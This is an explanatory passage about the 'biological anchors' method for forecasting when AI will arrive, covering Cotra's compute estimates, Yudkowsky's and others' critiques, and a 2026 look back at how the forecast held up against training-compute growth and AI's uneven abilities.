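The effect on the date is smaller because Cotra expected costs to fall exponentially. A factor of 250,000 is about 18 halvings. Falling prices and better algorithms, each halving the cost every 2.5 years, would achieve that in about 22 years, or 14 if spending also doubles every two years. Shor's lower figure, from the honeybee comparison, had a similar effect, moving Cotra's median from about 2050 to about 2035.

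### Where animal vision came in

Cotra took her brain figure from Carlsmith rather than deriving it from an eye. Carlsmith had relied mainly on the mechanistic method. Cotra used comparisons with animals to help decide how efficient AI was relative to a brain. She compared bees with vision networks, and a bee's brain with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft*. She thought AlphaStar and the bee's brain used similar amounts of running compute and were about equally impressive. Alexander couldn't see what this meant and asked, "Impressive at what?" The comparisons supported raising the brain figure from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, but a different judgement could easily have left it unchanged or raised it a hundredfold.

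Cotra left out vision networks when she estimated the number of parameters. Networks that only process images can use far more than 100 FLOP per parameter because they apply the same filters across the whole image, and she expected a transformative model to be more like a language model or a game-playing model.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet. That amount fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat.

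### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He pointed out that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general intelligence will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems reasonable because we know so little about how either would produce intelligence.

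Yudkowsky argued that the computation needed depends on how much people know about building minds. Better knowledge lowers the requirement, he said, but nobody can plot how fast knowledge grows or how much each advance lowers it. He compared Moravec's work on the retina to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Moravec could estimate what the retina computes, but he needed a different number. Yudkowsky added that if matching an animal's computing power were nearly enough to match its abilities, supercomputers should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

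Yudkowsky thought that a machine could in principle match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel many things that a chip could do more efficiently one after another. Its synapses are also noisy, and it uses roughly half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. This argument is about what is possible with enough knowledge, not how much computation the first such machine will use.

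He expected forecasts like Cotra's to be too late, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation and seldom lose one they have found. He also thought her rate of algorithmic progress gave absurd results when applied to the past. If algorithms only halve the computation needed every few years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to produce a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program.

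### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method very useful for setting limits on the date. A comment under Cotra's announcement compared her framework to a climate model. Someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck, for instance, can enter a different requirement and a different trend without abandoning the framework.

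Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's side with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts spaceships for the year when ships grow as large as the Moon. The scientist has measured a real trend, but a ship's size doesn't get it into space. Cotra answered that knowledge and computation can partly replace each other. At one extreme, someone with no idea how to design a mind could imitate evolution using an enormous amount of computation, so a better design counts as a reduction in the computation needed.

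That answer works only if better algorithms act like a multiplier on computing power. Alexander quotes Mark Xu, who suggested that each algorithm improves with more computation up to some level and then largely stops. New algorithms may save little computation at the scale where the old ones still worked, and they mainly help by making use of much more computing power. This would explain why the methods of 2006 couldn't produce AlphaGo at any reasonable cost, even though computing power drove most of the progress.

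Paul Christiano used data from chess to compare the effects of hardware and software. A team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern algorithms, or on far less than a thousandth with modern hardware and the old algorithms. But software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs couldn't make good use of the extra speed. Hardware therefore looks more important when the goal is something people can already do, which makes it hard to apply the result to a machine that nobody has built.

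One commenter drew a more limited conclusion from Xu's model. If researchers always find a good algorithm soon after they get the computing power for it, they should match biology by the time they have as much computing power as biology uses, or sooner if biology's algorithm is wasteful. On this reading, which is close to Karnofsky's position, the brain's computing power is an upper limit on the amount needed, and the actual amount could be lower. This conclusion still depends on the assumption that researchers find good algorithms quickly.

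### Did AI match a bee, a raven or a cat?

Jacob Cannell, whose table ranked animals and machines by the operations they perform while learning, thought Cotra's rule failed when applied to existing AI. He read it as implying that machines should have been far from matching primate vision, which image networks had already done. In one reader's restatement, Cotra's rule gives a date of around 2030 for a model as impressive as a bee or a raven, so if such models existed years earlier, the rule greatly overestimates the training they need.

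The reader doubted that they existed, but accepted that vision was a strong example. Most of the dispute was about VPT, an OpenAI program that had learned to play the video game *Minecraft* from recordings of people playing. Cannell ranked it with a cat. He first wrote that it played as well as expert humans, but withdrew this when an organiser of a *Minecraft* AI competition objected. He then claimed only that it could make diamond tools, which takes a long sequence of steps.

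Another reader pointed out that a patient trainer can teach a cat to follow commands and perform tricks, but that VPT could not learn such things. Cannell replied that a cat whose brain was wired to the game's controls would probably never make a diamond tool, while a program trained like VPT could probably learn to play a realistic cat simulator. The competition organiser thought that such a program would perform much worse than a cat if the simulator were as varied as the real world.

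Nobody could settle this, because the two sides had no common task on which to score both the cat and the program. In Shor's comparison, the bees and the networks at least both had to sort pictures. Comparing whole animals with programs mostly reflects which abilities the person judging finds impressive, so it is weak evidence for Cotra's tenfold adjustment and equally weak evidence against her rule.

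### Could it run on a gaming PC?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) asked only how much hardware it takes to run a human-level system once somebody knows how to build one and has spent a few years making it efficient. His standard for "human-level" was high, since he required the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that a single January 2023 gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor could run such a system at human speed.

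Byrnes treated the brain as an upper limit and revised Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate downwards. He put the number of spikes crossing synapses at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ a second and allowed 1 FLOP for each, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He argued that the real requirement could be perhaps 100 times lower, because running the brain's algorithm directly should take much less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. He gave no calculation for the factor of 100, but illustrated the argument with a game console from 1990 that ran at 3 megahertz. An exact simulation needed a PC about 1,000 times as fast, while rougher programs ran the same games well enough on a 25-megahertz machine.

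He estimated that what a brain has learned compresses to at most 100 billion bits, or about 12.5 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so by his estimate it has enough.

Byrnes doubted that leaving out the senses would greatly reduce the computing power needed. He thought that excluding processing irrelevant to general intelligence, such as smell, might halve it. Processing sensory input can still be too much for a very weak computer. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence could fit a human-level mind onto a 286, a chip from 1982. A critic replied that even a few operations on every pixel of live video would overload the chip, and Byrnes found this plausible.

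Byrnes's estimate can't be tested until somebody finds the efficient algorithm he assumes. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than 3,000 times his figure, even though it was for an easier test. Byrnes suspected that some of the forecasters were imagining larger versions of existing language models. He also noticed that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for a brain than for a system extrapolated from language models, and he had no good explanation. Even if he is right that a gaming PC could run such a system, training it might still take a data centre.

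### The forecast against the record

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a follow-up model for Coefficient Giving that measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, one FLOP today counts as ten FLOP in 2020. He also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

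Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a 2025 review in which John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but left out the growing length of training runs. Their main error was expecting algorithms to become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

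Part of this error came from using machine vision as the measure. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the savings already found, while harder frontier tasks left much more room for improvement. Halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain each year, so even if Cotra had used that rate unchanged, her estimate would have been well below the 3.0-fold gain that Epoch AI found.

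Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3×10²³ FLOP, so the medium-horizon estimate of 3×10³⁴ was 100 billion times larger. By a rough calculation, effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would cover that gap in about 20 years, around 2040. At 10.7-fold growth, it would take less than 11 years, which also leads to about 2030. Cotra's date was later than 2040, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow after 2025.

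The same growth rates give a rough estimate of current training compute. Alexander reports that physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, as fast as Cotra had expected from physical compute and better algorithms combined. Six years of such growth from GPT-3 would put the largest training runs of 2026 at roughly 7×10²⁶ FLOP. With algorithmic progress included, those runs would be equivalent to about 5×10²⁹ FLOP using the methods of 2020, a twentieth of Cotra's short-horizon median. But even the physical figure is several hundred times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years, so matching the brain's total was not enough with the methods people had.

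Running compute is harder to estimate, because the leading companies mostly don't publish the size of their models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* implies about 10 trillion parameters for one of the largest. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and four tokens a second, about the speed at which people read, such a model would use 8×10¹³ FLOP/s. That is a twelfth of Carlsmith's central brain estimate and less than a hundredth of Cotra's 10¹⁶. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need less. The 8×10¹³ figure is close to Byrnes's 10¹⁴, but 10 trillion parameters would not fit in a gaming PC's memory.

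Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date would come to look too late. But he had expected a new approach to overtake deep learning, and Alexander saw no sign of one by early 2026. Progress still came from larger data centres and steady improvements in efficiency, as Cotra had assumed. The brain figure remains untested because no system yet has the full range of human abilities. Uncertainty about horizons could also mask a tenfold or hundredfold error in it.

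Alexander thought the right horizon probably lay between Cotra's shortest and longest cases. By early 2026, AI could complete tasks that take people hours, according to measurements by the research group METR, so seconds were evidently too short. Years seemed too long, because people can usually split a long project into shorter parts. Using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. This may mean that averaging the anchors worked as Cotra intended, or that the high and low ones happened to cancel out.

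### Proofs before footwork

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim that certain computing problems are hard to solve even approximately (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A month later, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

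If the computing power that brains devote to an ability showed how hard it was for machines, machines should have mastered movement and sight first. A bee steers through a maze and lands on a chosen tube with a brain that Shor estimated at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The language model estimated above would use several thousand times as much. The bee isn't controlling a humanoid, and a program trained specifically to do that might do much better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which was built for general use. But too little computing power at run time is unlikely to explain the failures.

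Training data and feedback probably explain more. Mathematicians have written down a great deal of their reasoning, and a computer can check a formal proof. Recordings of bodies in motion are scarcer, and they leave out much of what a person feels while balancing or gripping something. Moravec had similarly observed in *Mind Children* that it was easier to give computers adult-level performance on reasoning tests than the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

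Cotra's horizons are also a poor guide to the order in which AI gained abilities. She listed writing code, customer service and repetitive but dexterous factory work as jobs that models could probably learn with short horizons. Models learned to write code quickly, but the factory work has taken longer. One of her examples of long-horizon training was a model that spends the equivalent of years trying to prove a theorem before getting any feedback. AI proved famous conjectures with far less than the 10³⁸ FLOP of her long-horizon estimate. Cotra had suggested one way to do this, by training a model on short steps of reasoning and then combining them into long arguments.

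Her forecast gives one date for a system that can transform the economy, so it doesn't account for a machine that surpasses mathematicians but fails at physical tasks such as holding a box. Someone who judged the AI of 2026 by its control of a body would think it much further from general intelligence than someone who judged it by its proofs. Performance is uneven even within vision. The best networks match people at labelling photographs, but GPT-6 Astra is still poor at counting objects. Compute estimates for an eye or a visual cortex don't predict that difference, because both tasks start from the same pixels.
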